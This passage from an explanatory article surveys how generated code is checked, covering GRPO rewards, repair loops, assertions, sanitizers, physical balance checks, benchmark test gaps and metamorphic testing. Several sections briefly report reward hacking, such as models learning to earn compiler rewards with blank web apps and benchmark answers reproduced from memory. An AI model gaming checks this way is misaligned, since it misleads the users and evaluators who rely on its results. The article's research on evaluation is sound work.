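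Small steps can still have a large effect, because the common training method GRPO compares programs within a group written for the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation

Suppose that seven of eight programs crash and earn 0.05, and one runs but gives the wrong output and earns 0.10. The average is 0.05625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so the wrong program's advantage is about 2.65. If seven programs earned 0 and one correct program earned 1, the correct program's advantage would also be about 2.65. So when the model can't yet solve a task, training can reinforce a wrong program that runs as strongly as it would reinforce a correct one. This may help the model progress towards a correct program, or it may only teach the model to avoid crashes.

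CodeRL compared each program's reward with that of a baseline program from the same model, so here too a program that failed a test (−0.3) counted as an improvement on a baseline that crashed (−0.6).

Most recent work avoids the problem by rewarding only programs that pass every test, according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. *CodeScaler* (2026) also describes a pass-or-fail reward from execution as the usual choice. With this reward, if no program in a group passes, all of them earn 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

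It isn't clear that partial credit solves this. Li and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, rewarding them either only for passing every test or for the share of tests passed. With GRPO, Qwen3-4B solved 46.4 percent of the test problems on a single attempt after training on full passes, and 44.2 percent after training on the share of tests. The difference was at most 0.3 points for the other two models. They explain that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being right. A brute-force program can pass most tests without being on the way to a correct solution, and a program that needs one small fix may fail nearly all of them. Running without a crash is an even poorer guide.

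The results from Jing and colleagues are harder to interpret, because it's unclear how much the partial credit in their reward helped. Training with the full reward raised the share of correct programs from 11.1 to 54.6 percent on 306 tasks. Without the ranking of failures, which provides the partial credit, the share reached only 39.5 percent, but it reached 50.0 percent with a plain reward for correctness, which doesn't rank failures either. Jing and colleagues trained each version once and caution that the results can't establish which parts of the reward are necessary.

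*SLMFix* (2025) notes that some training methods rely on compiler feedback alone because test suites are expensive to build and prone to errors. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports that when the reward for writing small web apps came only from the compiler and a style checker, about 74 percent of the apps compiled, but they displayed a blank page. Adding a reward from a language model that read the code and judged whether it accomplished the task removed this behaviour. *Kevin* (2025), a project on code for graphics processors, also found that models can learn to obtain a success signal without doing the task.

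The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution whenever a test oracle is available. In the work it describes, intermediate signals supplement the final tests.

### What repair loops do fix

Error messages can still help a model fix its code. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to five attempts at short Python problems and returned the error after each failure. Every model solved more problems, with gains of 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on the HumanEval benchmark and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The largest gain on MBPP was Gemini 2.5 Flash's, from 63.8 to 93.8 percent. Most of the gains came in the first two rounds of repair.

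These loops stopped only when the code passed the tests, so a program that ran but gave a wrong answer also went back to the model. Wrong answers were still harder to fix. The models repaired about 77 percent of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45 percent of failed assertions, where the program ran but gave the wrong result. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) also found that syntax and runtime errors often disappeared quickly while logical errors remained.

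Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, examined the failures that remained after up to five repairs by four Qwen2.5 models. Failed assertions made up 79 percent of these on BigCodeBench, 93 percent on LiveCodeBench and all 40 on HumanEval. They attribute this to the information in the error messages, since the interpreter often reports a crash close to the mistake, but the traceback from a failed assertion points to the same line of the test wherever the mistake is.

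If a mistake is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, and a bare "passed" or "failed" provides at most 1 bit. A model given only that message must mostly guess what went wrong. On BigCodeBench, the models tested resubmitted identical code in 28 percent of repair attempts.

Starting again sometimes works better than another repair. Adnan and Kuhn took the 1,014 cases on BigCodeBench in which a model's repair loop had ended with a failed assertion, and had the same model write six new programs for each without any feedback. In 227 cases (22.4 percent), at least one of the new programs passed. In those cases, the loop had kept revising a poor first attempt. A loop that stops at the first clean run would have accepted the program with the wrong answer before a fresh start could be tried.

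Most workflows still have to fix crashes before other checks can begin. A program that stops on line 3 has no output to compare with a reference, and a template that does not deploy provides no working service to test. GENIUS recovered about three quarters of the inputs that failed at first, and IaCGen's loop tripled the share of templates that deployed, so those files could at least be checked further. Reconstructing the equations in a MOOSE file is an exception because it needs only a file that parses. It can therefore be done before the first run, before the model might delete a term to get rid of an error.

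## How much is gained by adding checks to the run?

A harness that already runs generated code can check more than the exit code and the crash file. To measure how much another check helps, researchers run the same programs on the same inputs with and without it. Any extra faults they find are then due to the check, not to better inputs.

### Same inputs, different oracles

*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied this to compilers for neural networks. Such a compiler translates a model into faster code and keeps that code for later calls. Reusing it can give wrong results without a crash. In one PyTorch bug, a program calls a compiled function that adds 6 and 3 and gets 9. It then calls one that multiplies them and gets 9 again instead of 18, because PyTorch reuses the code for addition.

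They judged the same 50,074 test cases at five levels of checking, each of which includes the levels above it:

| Check | Faulty cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes only | 31 | 0 |
| Compare the numbers with an uncompiled run | 354 | 3 |
| Compare an uncompiled run with freshly compiled code | 382 | 3 |
| Compare shapes, data types, special values such as NaN, and stored state | 487 | 3 |
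| Test semantic properties, such as mathematical identities and bounds | 539 | 4 |

The crash-only check found less than 6 percent of what the full set found. The biggest gain came from comparing compiled and uncompiled runs, but a generated program rarely has a second version to compare with. The semantic checks are closer to what a harness could add to a single run, and they found 52 more cases at the cost of one more false alarm. (These are counts of test cases, and several can trigger the same bug. The whole search found 117 different bugs.)

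Crash-only checks did much better in a study of Java programs. Hossain, Filieri and colleagues (2023), in *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation*, re-examined 57 real bugs that TOGA, a tool that uses a neural network to write test oracles, was credited with finding. In 38 of the 57, the faulty program threw an uncaught exception, so running the test without TOGA's oracles would have exposed the bug. They also injected 51,385 faults into 25 Java systems through small code changes, such as altering an arithmetic operator. Running the inputs alone exposed 20,597 faults (40 percent). Adding assertions generated by EvoSuite, a Java test generator, raised the total to 30,411 (59 percent).

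Hossain and colleagues conclude that the crash-only check detected over half of both real and injected bugs. For the injected bugs, this is true only among those that at least one check detected, of which the crash-only check detected 68 percent. The result for real bugs has the same problem, since it is based on 57 bugs from a collection of 835.

Shrestha and Rutherford (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Assertions as Oracles*, got a far lower figure, also for Java. They injected faults into seven core Java classes and two sample programs, and the crash-only check caught less than 11 percent of them. They then enabled assertions that other people had written in the Java Modeling Language, a notation for stating what a method requires and guarantees. These caught about 53 percent of the remaining faults, for a total of roughly 58 percent.

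Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, also isolated the effect of assertions, using the developers' own tests for eleven Java projects. They changed the tests to execute every assertion but ignore its result. With working assertions, the tests detected 27.7 to 93.8 percent of the injected faults, depending on the project. When the results were ignored, the tests detected 10.0 to 59.6 percent, mainly through exceptions.

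These shares correspond to the likelihood ratios used earlier. If correct programs always pass, a check that catches a share c of wrong programs has a ratio of 1 / (1 − c).

| Faults injected into | Caught by crashes | Caught with assertions | Ratio, crashes only | Ratio with assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java classes (Shrestha and Rutherford) | Under 11% | About 58% | At most 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 25 Java systems (Hossain and colleagues) | 40% | 59% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
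| commons-csv (Rahman and colleagues) | 59.6% | 93.8% | 2.5 | 16 |
| jfreesvg (Rahman and colleagues) | 10.0% | 44.0% | 1.1 | 1.8 |

These ratios are rough. Some injected changes don't alter what the program does, so no check should catch them, and counting them as misses makes the checks look worse than they are. But each figure is for a whole set of tests, and a single run would detect fewer changes.

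The result in the EvoSuite row also depends on starting with a correct program. EvoSuite writes its assertions by running a program and recording the results, so for a newly generated program it would record any mistakes as expected behavior. The Java Modeling Language assertions are a better guide to what a user could gain, because they specify what the code should do.

A partial check can still be useful. Li and Offutt (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, compared six oracle strategies with a crash-only check and with a check of state invariants. A state invariant is a condition that must hold whenever the program is in a particular state, for example that an empty shopping basket has a total of 0. They recommend that testers check state invariants, and also outputs and parameter objects if they have time. *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based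 Testing* tested ten strategies and found that checking part of the state reveals nearly as many failures as checking all of it, and that checking less often works as well as checking more often. In both studies, checking only for exceptions was not effective.

### Why the shares differ so much

The programming language determines the minimum checks in any run. Java throws an exception if a program reads past the end of an array or calls a method on a missing object. C may continue with whatever is in memory. Python rejects an index that is too large, but it counts negative indices from the end of a list. If a simulation of the heated rod reads `u[i-1]` at i = 0, it gets the temperature at the far end of the rod, and the run is still clean.

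The kind of fault probably explains part of the gap between 11 and 40 percent. The programming language can't explain it, since both studies used Java. If a change removes a method call or makes a method return nothing, a later line may well fail. But a program usually still has a number to work with after a plus is changed to a minus, as in the compiler bug above, where 9 is a usable value.

The gain also depends on the inputs, because no oracle can catch a fault in code that never runs. EvoSuite searches for inputs that reach as much of the code as possible. For the 57 real bugs, TOGA's developers had also kept only inputs on which EvoSuite's tests failed on the faulty version, so every input was known to expose a bug. Rahman and colleagues used whatever tests each project's developers had written. These covered 97.7 percent of branch outcomes (the two ways each decision in the code can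 go) in commons-csv and 55.6 percent in jfreesvg.

Finally, the gain from adding checks depends on which faults are left. Many people already use the compilers that Ge and colleagues tested, and users tend to notice and report crashes. A repair loop similarly catches crashes in generated code, so any further gain has to come from another kind of check.

### Crashes and wrong answers in generated code

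Injected faults are a stand-in for the mistakes that models make. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) reports on generated code itself. About 78 percent of the incorrect programs had logical errors, meaning that the output didn't follow from the input as the prompt required. The rest had syntax or runtime errors. Open models with up to 34 billion parameters, including CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote the programs for tasks from standard coding benchmarks. A program counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

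If 78 percent of wrong programs run cleanly and nearly all correct ones do, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 (1 / 0.78). This raises a program's chance of being correct from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

Even that assumes the harness calls the generated function. Many generated Python files only define functions, and Python doesn't execute a function's body until something calls it. Such a file can therefore refer to an undefined variable in every function and still exit with code 0.

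The models in this study are much weaker than current ones, which make fewer mistakes of every kind. Wrong answers probably make up a larger share of the remaining failures now, as they did for GPT-5.2 in the quantum-computing experiment.

Analysing the code without running it doesn't help much with logical errors. Voronkova and colleagues tested how well several methods separate correct programs from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For programs written by DeepSeek-Coder, pylint scored between 53 and 61, depending on the benchmark. Their own method, which measures how strongly the model's attention connects the program to the prompt, scored between 69 and 86.

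### Making a wrong run stop

Exit codes are more useful if the program stops when something is wrong. There are several ways to make it stop, and most take little effort.

An assertion is a condition that the program tests as it runs, and it stops the program if the condition is false. Hoare's division program could end with this line:

```python
assert x == r + y*q and 0 <= r < y
```

The broken version that sets r and q to 0 now stops for x = 7 and y = 2. A contract attaches such conditions to a function, stating what must be true when it is called and what it guarantees when it returns. A simulator that takes temperatures in kelvin could require values above 100, which would stop a user who enters 25 and means degrees Celsius. It would also stop someone who wants to simulate a superconductor at 25 kelvin. Checks usually add little running time, unless the condition is itself a long calculation.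 Python skips `assert` statements when started with the `-O` option, so a check that must always run should raise an exception explicitly.

Sanitizers are for compiled languages such as C and C++. The compiler adds the checks, so the program has to be rebuilt to use them. AddressSanitizer checks memory accesses and stops the program when it finds an invalid one, such as a read past the end of an array. AddressSanitizer typically makes a program about twice as slow and increases its memory use.

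UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks for operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow. By default, it prints a message for most errors and lets the program continue, so the exit code can still be 0. The option `-fno-sanitize-recover` makes the program stop instead. In Java, `Math.multiplyExact(70000, 70000)` throws an exception where ordinary multiplication wraps around.

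If a model wrote only an input file, a sanitizer mostly tests the simulator. It can find a bug in LAMMPS, but it won't detect that the input file makes a niobium projectile fly a hundred times too fast.

Floating-point traps stop a program when a calculation overflows or produces an invalid result. In NumPy, one line turns the usual warnings into exceptions:

```python
np.seterr(over="raise", divide="raise", invalid="raise")
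```

With this line, the unstable simulation of the rod stops a little after step 2,100 instead of continuing to step 10,000 with NaN everywhere. Traps add little running time, but they raise false alarms in programs that divide by zero on purpose and deal with the infinities later. They also catch this error late, because the temperatures have already reached tens of millions by step 100 and the computer can still represent numbers that large. The rod's true temperature always stays between 0 and 1, so an assertion with those bounds (and a little room for rounding) would stop the run before step 100.

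For shell scripts, `set -euo pipefail` combines the two settings discussed earlier with `-u`, which stops the script if it uses an undefined variable. Without `-u`, if a script misspells OPTIONS in the line `simulate $OPTOINS`, the shell replaces the unknown variable with nothing and the simulator runs with its defaults. The three shell settings add no noticeable run time, although `-e` and `pipefail` can cause the false alarms already described.

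A harness can also check the output file without knowing what the answer should be:

```python
u = np.loadtxt("temperature.txt")
if u.size != 99 or not np.isfinite(u).all():
    sys.exit(1)
```

If the file is missing, `loadtxt` raises an exception. The test has to check the array's size because `np.isfinite(u).all()` is true for an empty array. As with CRASH files, the harness should start in an empty folder, or it may read the output of an earlier run. Checking the number of time steps in the output would probably have caught the GEOS file that lost its solver event.

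None of these studies measures what finite-value and file checks contribute on their own. The closest figure is from Ge and colleagues, who found 105 more faulty cases when they compared shapes, data types, special values and stored state. However, they had a reference run to compare with.

### A heat balance for the rod

Conservation checks use physics to test a result. Once the temperature of the heated rod stops changing, all the heat the rod produces must leave through its ends. The rod in the request produces 8 units, so 8 units must flow out.

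The flow through each end is the conductivity times the slope of the temperature there. In the Python program, both ends are at 0 and the nearest calculated points are a distance h away, so the check takes three lines:

```python
heat_out = k * (u[0] + u[-1]) / h
if not abs(heat_out - 8) < 0.16:
    sys.exit("heat balance violated")
```

For the correct program, `heat_out` is 7.92. The missing 0.08 is the heat produced in the half interval next to each end, which this formula leaves out. The check therefore allows a 2 percent error. Writing the condition as `if not ... <` makes the check also fail if the result is NaN.

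| Version | Midpoint temperature | Heat flowing out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 7.92 | Passes |
| Source left out | 0 | 0 | Fails |
| Sign error | −1 | −7.92 | Fails |
| Wrong conductivity, k = 2 | 0.5 | 7.92 | Passes |
| Both wrong, q = 16 and k = 2 | 1 | 15.84 | Fails |

The check catches the missing source, the sign error and the two mistakes that cancelled in the temperatures. It does not catch k = 2, because doubling the conductivity halves the temperatures and leaves the flow of heat unchanged.

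The number 8 has to come from the request. If the check compared `heat_out` with the program's own value of q, the version without a source would pass, since it produces no heat and none flows out. The mass-balance check for GEOS had this weakness, so the wrong injection rate passed.

The conductivity could also come from the request. With k = 1 in the formula, the version with k = 2 gives 3.96 and fails. But the version with q = 16 and k = 2 gives 7.92 and passes, because its temperatures are correct. Using both formulas would catch all four mistakes in the table, but so would comparing q and k with the request before running anything.

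Some mistakes pass both formulas because a balance tests the total heat, not where it was produced. Suppose a model puts the whole heat source at the middle of the rod instead of spreading it evenly. The total is still 8, and 4 units flow out at each end as they should, but the midpoint temperature is 2 instead of 1.

### Checks that miss the failure

An assertion can miss a failure because it checks the wrong thing. Baral and Offutt (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, call a test blind if it passes even though the program produces a wrong result. In data from the 2017 study of oracle strategies, 93 tests made a program fail, and the assertions in 28 of them did not detect the failure.

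They then asked students and professionals to write tests for small programs with known faults. Averaged over the faults, the students' tests missed 70 percent of failures in a quiz scheduler and 39 percent in a simpler calendar program, while the professionals' tests missed 95 percent in the scheduler. The last figure is based on only 14 failures, 13 of which the tests missed.

Some of the reasons are familiar from generated code. One fault in the calendar program gave August 30 days, and several testers copied this wrong output into their tests as the expected result. A model that writes assertions after reading its own code could easily do the same.

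Rahman and colleagues describe a less obvious case in commons-cli, a library for command-line programs. The tests execute all eight branch outcomes in the method `Option.toString`, which builds a description of an option, but they check only that the description exists and starts with certain text. Rahman and colleagues could reverse seven of the eight outcomes without making any test fail.

Added checks can also reject correct code. In the 25 Java systems, 47 percent of TOGA's assertions failed on code assumed to be correct. Most of these compared a result with an expected value, and TOGA usually predicted 0 or 1. Of the 51,385 faults, TOGA's correct assertions found only 105 that EvoSuite's assertions had missed.

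False alarms this common make a pass much weaker evidence that a program is correct. If a check rejects 80 percent of wrong programs, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5 when the check never rejects a correct program, but only about 2.7 when it also rejects 47 percent of correct ones. False alarms can do more harm in a repair loop, where the model may change correct code until it satisfies an incorrect assertion.

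TOGA relies on a small language model that is several years old. Later models did better when they had good documentation. In *Generating executable oracles to check conformance of client code to requirements* (2024), models wrote checks from the documentation of Java's standard library. They covered 90.3 percent of the properties stated there, and 96.0 percent of the checks tested their property successfully. One incomplete check was for an exception that Java should throw if a collection changes while a program is looping over it. The check simulated a change made by the loop itself, but not one made by another thread. Java's documentation is unusually thorough, though, and a two-sentence request gives a model far fewer properties to turn into checks.

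Tools can also improve existing assertions. *GAssert* (2021) starts from assertions that another tool, Daikon, infers by watching a program run. It searches for variants that raise no false alarms and miss as few faults as possible. In the evaluation, the improved assertions raised no false alarms and missed 40 percent fewer faults on average. People find this hard. In an earlier experiment, participants removed all the reported weaknesses from only 67 percent of the assertions they were given.

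Better assertions can't make up for missing inputs. Of the 12,822 branch changes that the tests in the eleven Java projects reached but did not detect, 53 percent never altered the path of any test, because the tests already went the way the change forced them to go. No assertion could have caught these changes in those runs. Only a test with a different input could catch them, if they can be caught at all.

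## How do tests, reference comparisons and proofs compare with a clean run?

A test of Hoare's division program might run it with x = 7 and y = 2 and check for a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 1. This takes more work than a crash-only check because somebody has to know the answer. If the expected output is right, a pass shows that the program gave the right result for that input. A pass is weak evidence about other inputs, since a program that always returns 3 and 1 would pass too.

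Early benchmarks for generated code used few tests. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short Python tasks with about eight test inputs each. In 2023, the EvalPlus project used a model to write more inputs, altered them automatically and took the expected outputs from reference solutions. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the larger test sets exposed wrong programs that had passed the original HumanEval tests.

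### Wrong patches that pass

Benchmarks for coding agents have the same problem with larger tasks. Each task in SWE-bench comes from an issue that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch is accepted if it passes the tests for the developers' fix and doesn't break older tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers.

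*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the existing tests. The researchers first had GPT-5 write tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. Then they had it write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

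In one task, a patch to Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' test used the password "secret", so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert the password to text. Python raises an exception if the password is a number, so even a check that only looks for crashes would have caught the mistake if it had used a numeric password.

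The top agent's scores give a rough likelihood ratio for passing the original tests. If the stronger tests were right about every patch, 37.8 percent of the agent's patches were wrong, and 16.6 percent were wrong but passed the original tests. The ratio for a pass is then 37.8 / 16.6, or about 2.3. This is weaker evidence than a 10-step LAMMPS run gave on the aluminium task. The tests check much more than that run did, but many of the agent's wrong patches contained mistakes the tests could not detect.

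The stronger tests may reject some correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and corrected 53 whose added tests depended on details of the developers' patch. With those tasks excluded, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2 percent. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the benchmark, rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

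Wrong patches often fix only the reported symptom. Yu and colleagues read 100 rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes an incomplete fix to Django's `escape` function, which replaces special characters in text for web pages. The change also affected `urlize`, which turns web addresses into links, but the tests never called `urlize`.

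The tests can also fail to check the requested change at all. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes to eight projects written in C. They ran the projects' own tests where they could, and two doctoral students then inspected every patch. For FFmpeg, a video-processing project, GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 test runs, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. In eight of the FFmpeg cases, GPT-4o had returned the code unchanged.

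Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the existing tests check only that everything else still works, and the unfixed program may well pass them. Across the seven projects with tests, 124 of GPT-4o's patches passed, and at most 60 of those were correct. GPT-4o is an old model and had one attempt at each change. Newer agents would get more of the changes right, but these tests would be no better at detecting the wrong ones.

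A test result, like an exit code, has to reach the harness intact. Wu and colleagues report that UTBoost's corrections to the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified, even though the patches and tests stayed the same. In an older study of repairs to PHP, the patched PHP interpreter helped run the tests used to evaluate it.

### Correct code that fails

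Tests can also reject correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features the description didn't mention.

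One set of tests for pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers had created as part of their fix. The task description didn't name the function, so a correct patch that used another name failed before any test could run. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks it examined, but it had chosen tasks that were hard for o3, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, which means at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

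A model can pass such a test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that all the models it examined could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned the release notes where the required parameter appeared. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too.

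Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 tasks in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer tasks, had a test that depended on a name or file path the agent couldn't infer. Groups of files with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar groups without one. When Ding removed just one of these names from the developers' correct code, the tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. Benchmarks whose tasks had been written or screened to match the tests had almost none of these problems.

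A user who writes tests for a model's code can avoid most of these false alarms by stating in the request every name and format the tests rely on.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Most requests come without tests, so coding agents write their own. A model that reads its code to decide what a test should expect can copy a mistake into the test, just as some testers copied a 30-day August into theirs. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) classify oracles by what could justify their verdicts. An oracle taken from the code can be justified only by that code, so it can detect later changes but not existing mistakes. A model that works from the request instead can still misread it the same way when writing the code and the test.

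Wu and colleagues measured how often this happens on 449 repair tasks. Of the patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests, 50 of 229 (22 percent) failed tests that the model had not seen. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33 percent) did. The models then revised their patches using the model-written tests. The number of passing patches rose by 22 for each model, but wrong patches accounted for 14 of that increase for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from wrong patches that passed the tests, much as a repair loop can produce files that run but are wrong.

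Current agents have the same weakness. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), passing their own tests barely lowered the agents' chance of having made a mistake. Ten agents worked through series of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. They submitted their work when they believed it was done, usually once their own tests passed, and it was then checked with hidden tests whose results they never saw. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 84 percent of the requests, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 66 percent.

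Asking a model to review the code didn't help much either. Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, and the models were right 53 percent of the time. If they were equally accurate on correct and incorrect code, their approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.53 / 0.47, or about 1.1. An outside check was more useful. When agents learned only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code, the share of series that ended with all hidden tests passing rose from 51 to 59 percent.

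Some of the agents' failures may be false alarms, because a model wrote the requests from the developers' tests and the two may not always match. Cuadron and Gupta had three families of models compare each request with its tests, which should have removed many of the mismatches. Even with some false alarms, independent tests would be a better check than the agent's own. A user can make the check partly independent by writing down a few inputs and expected outputs before the model writes any code.

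### When nobody knows the answer

If there are no expected outputs, one option is to have the model write the program several times and compare the results. When two programs return different results for an input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measure called incoherence. For a given task, let E be the probability that a newly generated program gives a wrong result on a random input, and I the probability that two such programs give different results. Two programs can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is, so

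I ≤ E + E = 2E.

Half the incoherence is a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose 90 percent of the programs for a task are correct and 10 percent return the same wrong value on every input. Two random programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is the incoherence, so the error rate must be at least 9 percent. It is actually 10 percent. If every program makes the same mistake, the incoherence is 0 and the error rate is 100 percent.

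Valentin and colleagues generated ten programs per task with each of 16 models and compared them on 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed in 69 percent of the MBPP tasks with errors and 66 percent of the HumanEval tasks with errors. They never disagreed when all the programs for a task were correct. Agreement is therefore about three times as likely when a task has no errors as when it has some.

Even when all ten programs agreed, the average error rate was 19 percent on MBPP, compared with 30 percent over all tasks, and 5 percent on HumanEval, compared with 11 percent. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions, if all ten programs implemented the same reasonable but unintended interpretation.

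According to the paper's abstract, the method identifies two thirds of incorrect programs, but the measurements are of tasks, not individual programs. A disagreement between programs shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. If nine programs agree and one differs, a user would probably pick one of the nine, which is sensible, but that program could still be wrong.

The method is cheap for short programs. Generating ten GPT-4o programs for each of the 426 MBPP tasks cost $8.81 in total, and the method detected 72 percent of the tasks with errors. It detected 40 percent with two programs per task and 81 percent with fifty, which cost $43.95. For simulations, running time can matter more than the cost of generating the files.

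Comparing several programs from one model works worst when the model tends to repeat a mistake. In the LAMMPS experiment, models often entered the projectile's speed as 2000 instead of 20, and ten scripts with that speed would agree with each other. Mughal and Bilal therefore rank agreement among one model's programs below comparison with an independently developed program. Using several models should help only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

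### Comparison with a trusted program

A trusted reference program can supply the expected output for any number of inputs. This is practical when a model rewrites an old program in another language or makes a slow one faster. The two versions should behave alike, so any difference is worth investigating.

Wu and colleagues report results of reference comparison for 638 patches to Java programs. Researchers compared each patched program with the developers' fixed version on randomly generated inputs. The comparison detected 274 of the 381 patches previously labelled wrong. It also flagged 16 of the 257 labelled correct, but closer inspection showed that 10 of those labels were mistaken, leaving 6 false alarms. With the labels corrected, 73 percent of wrong patches and about 2 percent of correct ones failed the comparison. A pass is therefore about 3.6 times as likely for a correct patch as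 for a wrong one.

Comparing programs raises false alarms when the request allows more than one behaviour, so somebody still has to decide whether each difference matters. Another study in the audit, PatchDiff, compared 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified with the developers' versions and found suspicious differences in 260. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the program should do.

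A formula can serve as the reference too. The heated rod with k = 1 and q = 8 has the exact solution u(x) = 4x(1 − x), which gives a temperature for every point in the program's result:

```python
x = np.linspace(0, 1, 101)[1:-1]
exact = 4 * x * (1 - x)
if not np.max(np.abs(u - exact)) < 1e-6:
    sys.exit("differs from the exact solution")
```

The correct program agrees with this formula apart from rounding, because its difference method is exact for a parabola. With k = 2, every temperature is half what it should be, so the check stops the program. Neither a clean run nor the heat balance based on the program's own k caught this mistake.

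The tolerance has to be strict enough. Somasekharan and colleagues used the normalised mean squared error for OpenFOAM, which for this rod is 0.5² = 25 percent. This result would fail their 10 percent limit but still get half a point.

Exact solutions exist mostly for simple problems, and someone who has one may not need a simulation. They are more useful for testing a generated program before using it on a harder problem, such as one with a different shape or varying conductivity. They help less with generated input files, because if the simple case and the real case need separate files, success on one doesn't show that the model wrote the other correctly.

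### Relations between results

Metamorphic testing replaces the unknown answer with a relation that must hold between the answers to several inputs. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, use the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can check every possible path. But if the connections work in both directions, the shortest path from a to b must be as long as the one from b to a:

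|P(G, a, b)| = |P(G, b, a)|

Here P is the program, G is the network and the bars stand for the length of the path. The program is faulty if the two lengths differ, but it may still be wrong in both directions if they match.

Such a simple relation can find mistakes in well-tested software. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found over 100 faults in two widely used C compilers by checking that a program's output for a given input stayed the same after removing code the program never executes for that input. Metamorphic testing also found new faults in three of seven small programs that researchers had been studying for twenty years.

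For the rod, doubling the heat source should double every temperature. A harness can change q, run the program again and compare, without knowing either answer. But all the wrong versions from the earlier sections pass:

| Version | Doubling the source doubles the temperatures | Heat balance, with the program's k | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Source left out | Passes | Fails | Fails |
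| Sign error | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Wrong conductivity, k = 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Both wrong, q = 16 and k = 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| All the heat at the middle | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Without the source, every temperature is 0, and twice 0 is still 0. A better relation is that more heat must make the rod warmer, which would catch the missing source and the sign error. No relation of this kind will catch k = 2, because the program correctly simulates a different rod. Such relations also miss many other mistakes in simulation inputs, where the simulator works properly but a setting has the wrong value.

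Comparison with the exact solution catches the k = 2 error and the misplaced heat, both of which pass the heat balance, but it misses the rod with q = 16 and k = 2, which fails the heat balance. Together, the two checks catch every error in this example.

### Proof

All the checks so far examine a limited number of runs, but a proof can cover every permitted input. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq let someone write a program, a statement about it and a proof in one language. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks every step of the finished proof, so users don't have to trust whatever wrote it. A language model can produce the proof by trial and error, because the kernel will reject any attempt that contains a gap.

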